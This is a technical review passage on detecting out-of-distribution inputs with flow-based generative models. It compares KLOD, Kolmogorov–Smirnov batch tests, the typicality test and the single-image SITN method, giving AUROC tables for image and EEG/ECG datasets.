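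Estimating a KL divergence from a few samples in thousands of dimensions is extremely hard in general. KLOD makes it a matter of arithmetic by fitting a Gaussian to the codes. If μ is the mean of the batch's codes, Σ is their covariance matrix and d is the number of dimensions, the divergence of the fitted Gaussian from the standard Gaussian prior is

½ (tr Σ − ln det Σ − d + μ · μ)

The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the coordinates' variances, and it grows when the codes are too spread out. The term −ln det Σ grows when they are too concentrated, either overall or in particular directions. The last term, μ · μ, is the squared distance of the batch's mean from the origin. The expression is zero only when the mean is zero and the covariance matrix is the identity.

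For the Gaussian with correlation 0.8, the mean is zero and the covariance matrix has trace 2, as under the prior. Its determinant is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the divergence is −½ ln 0.36 = 0.51. The divergence comes entirely from the dependence between the coordinates, since each coordinate by itself follows N(0, 1).

KLOD thus takes account of every direction at once, including those with variances of 0.2 and 1.8, whereas GOD1KS averages over directions in which the difference is mostly smaller. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of dependence in real data too. In all their experiments with Glow, the coordinates of foreign codes were more correlated with one another than those of in-distribution codes. They also fitted a Gaussian to the codes of NotMNIST's letters under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. When they drew new codes from this Gaussian and ran the flow backwards, they got blurred images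 that resembled letters, so the mean and covariance of the codes contain a good deal of information about the foreign dataset.

### What a fitted Gaussian can miss

KLOD can detect codes that are not Gaussian. Among all continuous distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the smallest KL divergence from a Gaussian prior. The fitted Gaussian's divergence from the prior is therefore a lower bound on the codes' true divergence, provided the batch is large enough to estimate the mean and covariance well. If the bound is large, the codes are far from the prior.

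A small KLOD score is less informative. Suppose the two coordinates of a latent code are independent and each lies close to −1 or +1 with equal probability. The mean is zero and the covariance matrix is close to the identity, so the KLOD score is near zero. But the KS distance from N(0, 1) along either axis is about 0.34, which is large enough to detect with a modest batch. GOD1KS and GOD2KS make no assumption about how the out-of-distribution data are distributed, which Jiang and colleagues consider an advantage over KLOD.

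Zhang and colleagues tested whether real codes are Gaussian by running the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard test of normality, on 2,000 codes from each dataset. In-distribution codes always passed. Foreign codes usually passed when the foreign images varied about as much as the training images or less, as with SVHN under a flow trained on CIFAR-10 (p = 0.25). CIFAR-10's codes failed under a flow trained on SVHN (p < 0.000001). Passing means only that there was no evidence against normality, and 2,000 codes is a small sample in hundreds of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues report that KLOD's formula works even better on the kinds of dataset whose codes failed, because those codes tend to be widely spread and have a large trace.

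### Too few codes for a covariance matrix

KLOD's formula fails when the batch has no more codes than dimensions. Two points in a plane always lie on a line, so their variance perpendicular to that line is zero. Similarly, ten codes with 3,072 coordinates vary in at most nine directions around their mean, and their variance in the remaining 3,063 is zero. The determinant of the covariance matrix is the product of the variances along its principal directions, so it is also zero, and −ln det Σ is infinite. Every batch of ten therefore gets the same infinite score, whether or not its images are out-of-distribution.

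It takes at least 3,073 images to make the determinant of the estimated covariance matrix positive, and many more to estimate the determinant well. The matrix has 4,720,128 distinct entries, while ten codes contain only 30,720 numbers. GOD1KS and GOD2KS avoid this problem by using random projections, which don't require estimating the covariance matrix.

When Jiang and colleagues reproduced KLOD for their comparisons, they encountered these singular matrices and kept only the last term of the formula, μ · μ. Their published KLOD results are therefore for the squared length of the batch's mean code, which does not respond to correlations as KLOD was designed to. In the example with correlations of +0.5 and −0.5, the foreign codes have the same mean as the prior. Under the simple perfect flow, this score has an AUROC of 0.567 for every batch size, because averaging more codes shrinks the in-distribution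 and foreign means by the same factor. A score that used the full covariance matrix would separate the two distributions almost perfectly in a large enough batch.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues revised the KLOD paper after GOD2KS appeared. In that version, *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2022), they also say that the squared mean alone does not perform well, and that someone could manipulate it by adding a fixed vector to every image, which moves the centre of the dataset.

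Their own solution for small batches, KLODS, splits each code into shorter vectors. Glow produces its code in three stages, and KLODS uses only the part from the last stage, which tends to represent features more specific to the training images. This part is a 4 × 4 grid with 48 channels, or 768 numbers. KLODS treats the 16 numbers in each channel as a separate vector, so one image yields 48 vectors in 16 dimensions, and ten images yield 480. The covariance matrix then has only 136 distinct entries, and KLOD's formula gives a finite score.

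The split is valid for in-distribution codes because any 16 coordinates of a standard Gaussian vector are themselves standard Gaussian. For out-of-distribution codes, it works well only if the channels have similar patterns of dependence, since differing patterns could cancel out when pooled. Zhang and colleagues found that in almost every channel, neighbouring positions on the grid were the most strongly correlated, much like neighbouring pixels in an image. Splitting the code the other way, into 16 vectors of 48 numbers, worked less well for small batches.

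In a comparison on Glow with batches of five, KLODS had an average AUROC 9.1 percentage points higher than GOD2KS. But the split discards any dependence between channels, and lowering the contrast of out-of-distribution images weakens the dependence within each channel. KLOD without the split did better than KLODS on low-contrast ImageNet images under a flow trained on CIFAR-10.

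## How the latent batch tests performed

A large enough batch will reveal a difference between two distributions along almost any random direction. Jiang and colleagues tested whether five or ten images are enough. They trained RealNVP and Glow on one dataset at a time, split each dataset's test images into batches of 5, 10 or 20, and measured how well each score separated out-of-distribution batches from in-distribution ones.

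The experiments compared GOD1KS and GOD2KS with the typicality test's distance ε̂ and with KLOD, reduced to the squared length of the batch's mean code. All the scores used the same flows, but these were trained for the length that suited GOD2KS. The flows were small, with a single block in RealNVP and two or three blocks of three steps each in Glow. The KS tests used 50 random directions with RealNVP. With Glow, they used 100 for greyscale images and 200 for colour.

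### Results with RealNVP

The table gives the AUROC for batches of ten from clearly different datasets. KMNIST consists of Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST.

| Trained on, tested on | Typicality | KLOD (squared mean) | GOD1KS | GOD2KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST, KMNIST | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
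| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The KS tests' worst results are better than those of competing methods, though the KS tests are not the best on every pair. GOD2KS never falls below 0.90 in this table, while typicality falls to 0.81 and KLOD to 0.35.

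With batches of five, the rival methods scored higher more often. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, typicality scored 1.00 and KLOD 0.99, compared with 0.89 for GOD1KS and 0.93 for GOD2KS. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, typicality was slightly ahead at 0.89, and the KS tests scored 0.88 and 0.83. With batches of 20, GOD2KS scored at least 0.99 on every pair in the table.

KLOD probably succeeds on CelebA because the faces resemble one another, which would give their codes a common offset from the origin. The squared mean measures such an offset in all 3,072 dimensions at once. For ten codes that follow the prior, it is about 307, give or take 8. An offset of length 6 raises it to about 343, which is easy to detect. But the same offset shifts the projections onto a typical random direction by only 0.11 standard deviations, far too little for a KS test to detect with ten numbers. Averaging over 50 directions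 recovers only part of the lost sensitivity.

The squared mean also depends on how spread out the codes are. If the codes have mean m and covariance matrix Σ, its expected value for a batch of b codes is

|m|² + (tr Σ)/b

Suppose the SVHN codes have a variance of 0.8 per coordinate and the in-distribution codes have a variance of 1. For batches of 10, the second term is then 246 for SVHN and 307 for the in-distribution data, so SVHN looks more normal unless its offset adds more than 61. For batches of 20, that threshold falls to 31. This would explain why KLOD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was below 0.5 but rose with batch size, from 0.29 for batches of 5 to 0.35 for batches of 10 and 0.46 for batches of 20.

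Jiang and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged batches that are foreign, so AUPR depends on how common foreign batches are. With SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, about 28% of the test images are foreign. For batches of five, GOD2KS had an AUROC of 0.93 but an AUPR of only 0.70, while typicality had 1.00 on both measures. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still raise many false alarms when foreign batches are in the minority.

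In the opposite direction, about 72% of the images are foreign, so even the worst possible detector, which ranks every foreign batch below every in-distribution batch, gets an AUPR of 0.51. Jiang and colleagues count an AUPR below 0.5 as a failure, so that detector would pass on this pair.

### The one-sample test fails on Glow

With Glow, GOD1KS often ranked the batches in the wrong order. These are again results for batches of ten.

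| Trained on, tested on | Typicality | KLOD (squared mean) | GOD1KS | GOD2KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST, KMNIST | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
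| CelebA, SVHN | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.00 means that the test rated practically every batch of Japanese characters as more normal than the batches of clothes, which the flow had been trained to model. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to out-of-distribution codes lying closer to the prior than in-distribution codes. Larger batches made the ranking worse. For CelebA against CIFAR-10, the AUROC of GOD1KS fell from 0.36 with batches of five to 0.27 with ten and 0.17 with 20.

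On SVHN against CIFAR-10, the squared mean separated the batches perfectly while GOD1KS ranked them backwards. This would happen if the in-distribution codes were too concentrated. If they had a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction and the out-of-distribution codes had the prior's value of 1, the true KS distance from the prior would be 0.16 for the in-distribution codes and zero for the others. GOD1KS would then rank the batches backwards, but the squared mean would rank them correctly because it would be on average four times as large for out-of-distribution batches.

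On FashionMNIST against MNIST, both scores ranked in-distribution batches as more anomalous than out-of-distribution ones. The in-distribution latent codes may have been too spread out, or centred away from the origin.

GOD2KS corrects these errors by comparing each batch with the training codes instead of the prior. Its AUROC was 1.00 on FashionMNIST against KMNIST and 0.99 on SVHN against CIFAR-10. It was also the only one of the four scores to stay above 0.5 with both flows on all 17 dataset pairs in the main comparison, although it was close to chance on LSUN with Glow.

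With RealNVP, the two KS tests performed almost equally well, and GOD1KS was slightly better on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A user with only in-distribution data could not tell from such results whether GOD1KS would work with another flow. GOD2KS takes little more computation, so there is little reason to prefer the one-sample test.

### KLOD's original results and the reproduction

KLOD did much better in the paper that introduced it, by Zhang and colleagues, than in the reproduction by Jiang and colleagues. The table compares the AUROCs that the two groups reported for KLOD on Glow with batches of ten.

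| Trained on, tested on | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 1.000 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.991 | 1.00 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.67 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 1.000 | 0.88 |

The reproduction used only the squared mean, not the full KLOD score. Zhang and colleagues also used a much larger Glow, with 32 coupling layers in each of three stages, and kept only the 768 numbers in the last stage's latent code. The comparison therefore does not show how the full KLOD score would have performed on the small flows.

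Ten codes in 768 dimensions still have a singular covariance matrix, so KLOD's formula gives every batch an infinite score. Identical scores would produce an AUROC of 0.5, but the AUROCs in the original results are far from that. The scores may depend on an adjustment to the formula or on rounding errors, which can make a computed determinant tiny instead of exactly zero.

Variational autoencoders are a fairer test of the formula because their latent codes are much shorter. Zhang and colleagues used 16 latent dimensions for SVHN and 32 for CIFAR-10. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, KLOD's AUROC rose from 0.909 with batches of 10 to 1.000 with batches of 25. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 0.918 with batches of 25 to 1.000 with batches of 50. In both cases, only the larger batch had more images than the code had dimensions. This suggests that KLOD works well once a batch is large enough to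 estimate the covariance matrix. However, the typicality test did at least as well in all four cases, with AUROCs of 0.998 or higher.

KLOD's advantage is clearer on images designed to defeat the typicality test. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, KLOD and KLODS both detected the high-contrast house numbers perfectly in batches of ten. On faces with lowered contrast, KLOD scored 1.000 and KLODS 0.945.

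Low-contrast ImageNet images were harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, KLODS reached an AUROC of only 0.743 and KLOD 0.948. Splitting each code into 16 vectors of 48 numbers, instead of 48 vectors of 16, raised the KLODS score to 0.994. With only two images per batch, the same change lowered it from 0.682 to 0.632, so the better split depends on the batch size.

Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the codes of foreign images to the length typical of the prior and ran the flow backwards. The resulting images resembled the originals. KLODS still detected them, although some experiments with CIFAR-10 needed about five more images per batch. Much of the information about an image is therefore in the direction of its code, and a score based on length alone discards that information.

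The typicality test can also fail on batches that mix two foreign datasets. Using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tested an equal mix of SVHN's house numbers and CelebA's faces. The typicality test detected batches of ten almost perfectly when they came from only one of these datasets, but its AUROC on the mixture was 0.528, compared with 0.998 for KLODS. House numbers have unusually high likelihoods under this flow and faces have unusually low ones, so the average likelihood of a mixed batch can look normal.

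The choice of model affects the typicality test as much as it affects KLOD. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA with batches of five, the typicality test's AUROC was 1.000 with the large Glow but 0.55 with the small one and 0.67 with RealNVP. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports 0.316 for the same pair and batch size with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. A ranking of batch tests from one flow may therefore not hold for another. The 2022 revision of the KLOD paper, which found KLODS ahead of GOD2KS on average, also used Glow.

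### Pixels, autoencoders and other distances

Because GOD2KS also works on raw pixels, Jiang and colleagues could check whether training a flow is worthwhile. They used batches of ten.

| Trained on, tested on | Glow codes | RealNVP codes | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
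| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The flow helps most when SVHN is the training set. But pixels alone are enough for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and they work better than RealNVP's codes for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Designers of detectors should therefore try the pixel version first, since it requires no training.

One likely reason for the flow's advantage is that neighbouring pixels are similar. An image's overall brightness affects most projections of its pixels, so different directions partly repeat the same measurement. If brightness fully determined every projection, all 50 directions would give the same KS distance, because rescaling the numbers does not change it, and averaging would not help. The coordinates of a good latent code are nearly independent, so each new direction adds information.

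Jiang and colleagues next added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the foreign images. With latent codes, every AUROC was 1.00 at all four noise levels. With pixels, the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 rose gradually from 0.62 to 0.93. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it first fell from 0.90 to 0.86, then rose to 1.00. SVHN's pixels vary less than CIFAR-10's, so a little noise may have made the two datasets more alike.

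Random projections also did better than an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images) on both FashionMNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Jiang and colleagues applied KS tests to each coordinate of the compressed code, with 20 to 400 coordinates, and to the same number of random projections. They tested only one autoencoder design and acknowledge that a more complex one might do better.

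The choice between the KS and Cramér–von Mises distances mattered less. The largest difference was on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with batches of five, where GOD2KS scored 0.82 with KS and 0.71 with Cramér–von Mises. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, Cramér–von Mises scored about 0.02 higher.

Differences of a few hundredths in AUROC should not decide the choice of method. GOD2KS on CIFAR-10 against CelebA has an AUROC of 0.90 in the main comparison and 0.93 in the comparison of distances, although both use the same kind of flow and batch size. Jiang and colleagues give no error bars, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with new training runs or random directions.

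### Brain and heart signals

Besides images, Jiang and colleagues tested electrical recordings of the brain (EEG) and heart (ECG). They cut four six-hour sleep recordings into 8,640 ten-second strips of 2,500 measurements each. They trained a RealNVP on one kind of signal and used the other as out-of-distribution data. The table gives the AUROC for batches of ten with 200 random directions.

| Trained on, tested on | Typicality | KLOD (squared mean) | GOD1KS | GOD2KS |
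|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, ECG | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| ECG, EEG | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The two-sample test is again the most consistent, although typicality and KLOD are better when the flow learns the heart signal. Jiang and colleagues attribute typicality's failure to overlapping likelihoods. A mismatch between the likelihoods of training and test strips probably contributed too, since a score of 0.15 is far below what guessing would give.

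The test is small and fairly easy. Only a tenth of the strips, or about 86 batches of ten, were available as in-distribution test cases. The split was random, so training and test strips came from the same four recordings. The experiment does not show whether GOD2KS would accept ordinary EEG from a new patient, which matters more in a clinic than telling a brain signal from a heartbeat.

### Better generators can be worse detectors

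Both tests detected SVHN less well with a larger flow, even though it generated noticeably better images. Jiang and colleagues trained their small Glow and a larger one on CIFAR-10. The larger flow had twice as many hidden channels and 16 steps per block instead of three. On batches of ten SVHN images, its AUROCs were 0.96 with GOD1KS and 0.95 with GOD2KS, compared with 0.99 for both tests on the small flow.

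The difference was larger for RealNVP. With CelebA as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, a one-block RealNVP that generated blurred faces had AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 on the two tests. A 16-block version generated sharper faces but had an AUROC of 0.88 on both.

Longer training sometimes had a similar effect. Each cell below gives the AUROCs of GOD1KS and GOD2KS, in that order, for the larger versions of the flows on batches of ten.

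| Training epochs | Glow: CIFAR-10, SVHN | Glow: FashionMNIST, MNIST | RealNVP: CelebA, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.87, 0.84 | 0.92, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.88 |

Detection usually improved with more epochs (passes through the training data), as it did for RealNVP here. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, Glow's detection got worse as the images it generated improved.

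Jiang and colleagues explain that detection depends on how far apart the in-distribution and foreign scores are, whereas training only improves the fit to the in-distribution data. In a worse flow, both kinds of code may be further from the prior, but the gap between their distances can be larger. Suppose a poor flow gives in-distribution codes a standard deviation of 1.2 and foreign codes one of 2, so that their KS distances from the prior are 0.04 and 0.16. A better flow might reduce the standard deviations to 1 and 1.3, and the distances to 0 and 0.06. The in-distribution codes now match the prior, but the gap has halved from 0.12 to 0.06.

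This example applies to GOD1KS. GOD2KS does not use the prior, so its decline from 0.95 to 0.84 needs a slightly different explanation. A flow can concentrate the difference between two datasets in a few directions, where random projections rarely pick it up. Training does not prevent this because it uses no foreign data.

Image quality is therefore a poor guide for choosing a flow for these tests. Likelihood is also an unreliable guide, because the small and large Glows had similar likelihood histograms but different detection results.

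### Making a batch from one image

Jiang and colleagues also tried to apply their tests to single images. They made copies of each image by rotating it, cropping and resizing it, and changing its colours, then treated the original and its copies as a batch. The table gives the AUROC with RealNVP for batches of 40 made this way, alongside two scores that use only the original image.

| Trained on, tested on | Likelihood | Complexity-corrected likelihood | GOD1KS | GOD2KS |
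|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FashionMNIST, KMNIST | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Batches made from copies of a single image correct the likelihood's reversed order on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but on the other pairs they bring little or no improvement over the plain likelihood. They are also far less useful than batches of different images. GOD2KS reached an AUROC of 0.98 with ten different SVHN images, but only 0.82 with 40 versions of one image.

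Forty copies of an image contain little more information than the image itself, so they cannot replace 40 independent draws. Altering an ordinary image can also make it look out-of-distribution. An upside-down horse, for example, is unusual in CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving the image unaltered and testing its latent code as a sample of thousands of numbers.

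## Testing one input by the coordinates of its latent code

A single latent code contains enough numbers for a goodness-of-fit test. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the density of a code is the product of its coordinates' densities, so drawing one code with 3,072 coordinates is the same as making 3,072 independent draws from N(0, 1). If the flow fits well and the image comes from the training distribution, the coordinates of its code should look like such a sample. Bomatter and colleagues base their detector on this, so it doesn't need a batch of inputs.

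The larger sample makes a KS test far more sensitive. Its 5% critical value is 0.025, compared with 0.41 for a batch of ten images. Changes to a few coordinates are still hard to detect, because altering 30 of the 3,072 moves the empirical distribution function by at most 30/3,072, or about 0.01, however large the changes.

### Three codes that are not Gaussian noise

Three artificial codes, each with 3,072 coordinates, show what a test has to examine. A typical draw from the prior has a length of about 55.4, give or take 0.7.

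| Code | Length | KS distance from N(0, 1) | Independent coordinates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0.500 | No variation to test |
| Equal numbers of −1 and +1, in random order | 55.4 | 0.341 | Yes, very nearly |
| A Gaussian sample sorted by size | About 55.4 | Usually below 0.025 | No |

The code of all zeros has the highest density under the prior, so by the latent term of the likelihood it is the least anomalous code possible. But the KS test easily rejects it, because the empirical distribution function of its coordinates jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, where the Gaussian distribution function equals 0.5. The KS distance is therefore 0.5.

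The code of plus and minus ones has a squared length of exactly 3,072, the average for a draw from the prior, so it passes a test of length. Its latent term is also exactly average. But half of its values are −1, while only 15.9% of draws from a standard Gaussian are at or below −1. The KS distance is therefore 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341, almost 14 times the critical value. *Out of Distribution Detection With Reconstruction Error and Typicality Based Penalty* (2023) criticises typicality tests on latent codes for relying on length alone.

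Sorting the coordinates of a Gaussian sample changes neither its length nor its KS distance, since neither depends on their order. But the sorted code does not resemble noise, because each coordinate is almost equal to its neighbours. Detecting this requires a test of independence.

Real codes can have the same defect in a milder form. *OSVE* (2026), a paper on video editing, trained an encoder to turn video frames into noise from which an image generator can rebuild them. Across 1,000 of these codes, the values had almost no skew and a KS distance of 0.069 from N(0, 1). They look close to Gaussian, though a KS test with thousands of coordinates would still reject N(0, 1). The arrangement of the values was much further from noise. Slow variations across the code had about seven times as much power as rapid ones, whereas independent noise has equal power in both. The outlines of the original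 frame were also faintly visible in the code.

### An earlier test for white noise

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* had already treated one image as a long sequence of numbers and tested it for correlations. It gives an example that a test of the vector's norm cannot catch, in which one pair of numbers, drawn from a circle of radius √2, is repeated to fill the sequence. The average squared value is exactly 1, as for Gaussian noise, but each number after the second equals the one two places before it.

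The Box–Pierce statistic detects such repetition:

Q = d (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²)

Here d is the length of the sequence and ρ_l is the estimated correlation between numbers l places apart. For independent noise, Q averages about L, the number of separations tested. A true correlation of 0.1 at one separation adds about 31 to Q when d = 3,072, so even weak correlations raise Q noticeably in a long sequence.

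That paper tests sequences of prediction errors instead of a flow's latent codes. A model predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones, and the test checks whether its errors are uncorrelated. This is a weaker condition than independence, and a model can meet it by predicting only averages, not whole distributions. With a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the test had an AUROC of 0.83 on single SVHN images, compared with 0.16 for the likelihood. A linear model reached 0.95, which suggests that simple correlations between pixels account for much of the difference between these two datasets.

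### The two statistics of SITN

Signal in the Noise (SITN), the method of Bomatter and colleagues, tests both the values of a code and their arrangement. It works as follows:

1. Run the flow backwards from the image to get its code Z.
2. Compute the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the values of Z with N(0, 1) and gives extra weight to the tails.
3. Compute the power spectrum of Z and divide its standard deviation by its mean.
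4. Convert each statistic to a quantile, the share of held-out in-distribution images whose value is no higher.
5. Take the larger quantile as the score.

Choosing Anderson–Darling over KS matters when only a few coordinates are extreme. Moving 30 coordinates of a Gaussian code to 6 raises the KS distance by at most 0.01, but the Anderson–Darling statistic then averages nearly 7, above its 5% critical value of 2.49. The Anderson–Darling statistic is about 550 for the code of plus and minus ones.

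The power spectrum describes the arrangement. A Fourier transform expresses the sequence as a sum of waves, and the spectrum gives the power of the wave at each frequency. In Gaussian noise, the powers vary by chance around a common average. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the ratio

S_CV = (standard deviation of the powers) / (mean of the powers)

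is close to 1. Correlations between coordinates concentrate the power in some frequencies and raise the ratio. For the sorted Gaussian sample, treated as one long sequence, most of the power is in the few slowest waves and the ratio is about 18. Bomatter and colleagues prefer this ratio to tests of the Box–Pierce type because it covers all separations at once, so nobody has to choose a maximum separation L.

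Each statistic detects a code that the other misses. The spectrum ratio is close to 1 for the plus and minus ones when their order is random, and the Anderson–Darling statistic is ordinary for the sorted sample. Some codes pass both tests, such as a Gaussian sample sorted by absolute value and then given random signs. Its values are still Gaussian and neighbouring numbers are uncorrelated, but their magnitudes grow steadily from one end of the code to the other. Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that no single test can detect every form of dependence, and suggest trying other statistics.

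Changes of scale also leave the spectrum ratio unchanged, since multiplying a code by 2 multiplies both the standard deviation and the mean of its powers by 4. If foreign codes follow N(0, a²) in every coordinate, only the Anderson–Darling statistic can detect them. Under a perfect flow, the statistic's average exceeds the 5% critical value when a differs from 1 by about 4%. A test of the code's length would be more sensitive to this change, because at a 4% difference the squared length would be more than three standard deviations from its average for a = 1.

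Solving the flow's differential equation takes most of the computing time, and the two statistics add almost nothing to it. SITN also does not use the volume term.

### Combining and calibrating the statistics

Suppose an image's Anderson–Darling statistic is higher than that of 60% of held-out images, and its spectrum ratio is higher than that of 97%. Its SITN score is the larger of these two fractions, 0.97, so one unusually high statistic is enough to give an image a high score.

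Flagging every score above 0.95 would produce more than 5% false alarms. If the two statistics are independent, both stay below their 95% points in only 0.95² ≈ 90% of in-distribution images, and the other 10% or so would trigger an alarm. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the held-out images in half, using the first half to compute the quantiles of each statistic and the second to estimate the distribution of the combined score. The detector flags an image if its score falls in the top fraction α of that distribution.

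They prove that, with n held-out images in total, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those images. (The proof combines two bounds that can each fail with probability δ, so 1 − 2δ would be safer.) The guarantee is loose. For the 5,000 held-out images in their CIFAR-10 experiments and δ = 0.05, the two extra terms add up to 0.146, so a target of 5% guarantees only that the rate is below about 20%.

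A simpler argument gives a much better bound. Once the first half has fixed the quantiles, the SITN score is an ordinary score, and the second half provides a fresh sample of its values. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound for those 2,500 images limits the excess to about 0.027, apart from a small allowance for tied scores. The 5% target would therefore guarantee a rate below about 8%. In the experiments, the measured rate on CIFAR-10's test images followed the target closely.

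Tippett's method needs no second half because it assumes that the statistics are independent. For a 5% false-alarm rate, it sets the threshold at √0.95, or about 0.975. On CIFAR-10 it gave only slightly fewer false alarms than intended. When Bomatter and colleagues combined Anderson–Darling with KS, which responds to much the same deviations, Tippett's method became far too strict, while the threshold from held-out data remained accurate.

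Taking the maximum is less effective when two statistics each provide moderate evidence. Fisher's method instead multiplies the p-values. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* uses it to combine the typicality test with a test on the gradient of the log-likelihood, and finds the combination more accurate overall. If two independent tests both have a p-value of 0.06, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.024, while the maximum of the quantiles gives 0.116. If the p-values are 0.01 and 0.9, Fisher's method gives 0.051 and the maximum gives 0.020. SITN's rule of taking the maximum is therefore better for foreign images that violate one property of the prior badly than for those that violate several slightly, where Fisher's method works better.

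### Results on single images

Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow-matching model on each dataset and used it to compute all the scores. They compared SITN with a single-image version of the typicality test and with density of states estimation (DoSE), which detects unusual values of the likelihood and its two terms. The table gives the AUROC for single images.

| Trained on, tested on | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
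|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN clearly outperforms the other scores on the three pairs where they do poorly. Its lowest AUROC was 0.671, for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA. The confidence intervals are narrow (about ±0.003 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN), but they reflect only the choice of test images. Only one flow was trained on each dataset, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

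Combining the likelihoods of several models worked much less well. The WAIC method averages the models' log-likelihoods for an image and subtracts their variance, on the theory that the variance is higher for foreign images. With five flow-matching models trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC had an AUROC of only 0.332 on SVHN, because the variance was about as high for SVHN's house numbers as for CIFAR-10's own images.

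SITN also compares well with the batches that Jiang and colleagues made from altered copies of one image, which reached an AUROC of at most 0.85 on SVHN with a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10. On LSUN's scenes, those batches reached 0.45 to 0.48, worse than the plain likelihood's 0.60. Using 40 images in a batch instead of 10 raised the AUROC by at most 0.01 on either dataset. SITN used a different flow, so comparing its results with these does not isolate the effect of the test.

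Bomatter and colleagues next used CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage at several strengths. The table gives some of the AUROCs, with all strengths pooled.

| Damage | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Pixelation | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Motion blur | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Fog | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
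| Gaussian blur | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Average over all 19 kinds | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The likelihood averaged 0.59. SITN's advantage was greatest for damage that imposes a pattern on the image, such as the blocks left by JPEG compression. SITN's lowest result was 0.60, for changes of contrast. It was also slightly worse than the other scores at detecting added noise, possibly because random noise in the pixels remains fairly random in the code and so barely changes the power spectrum.

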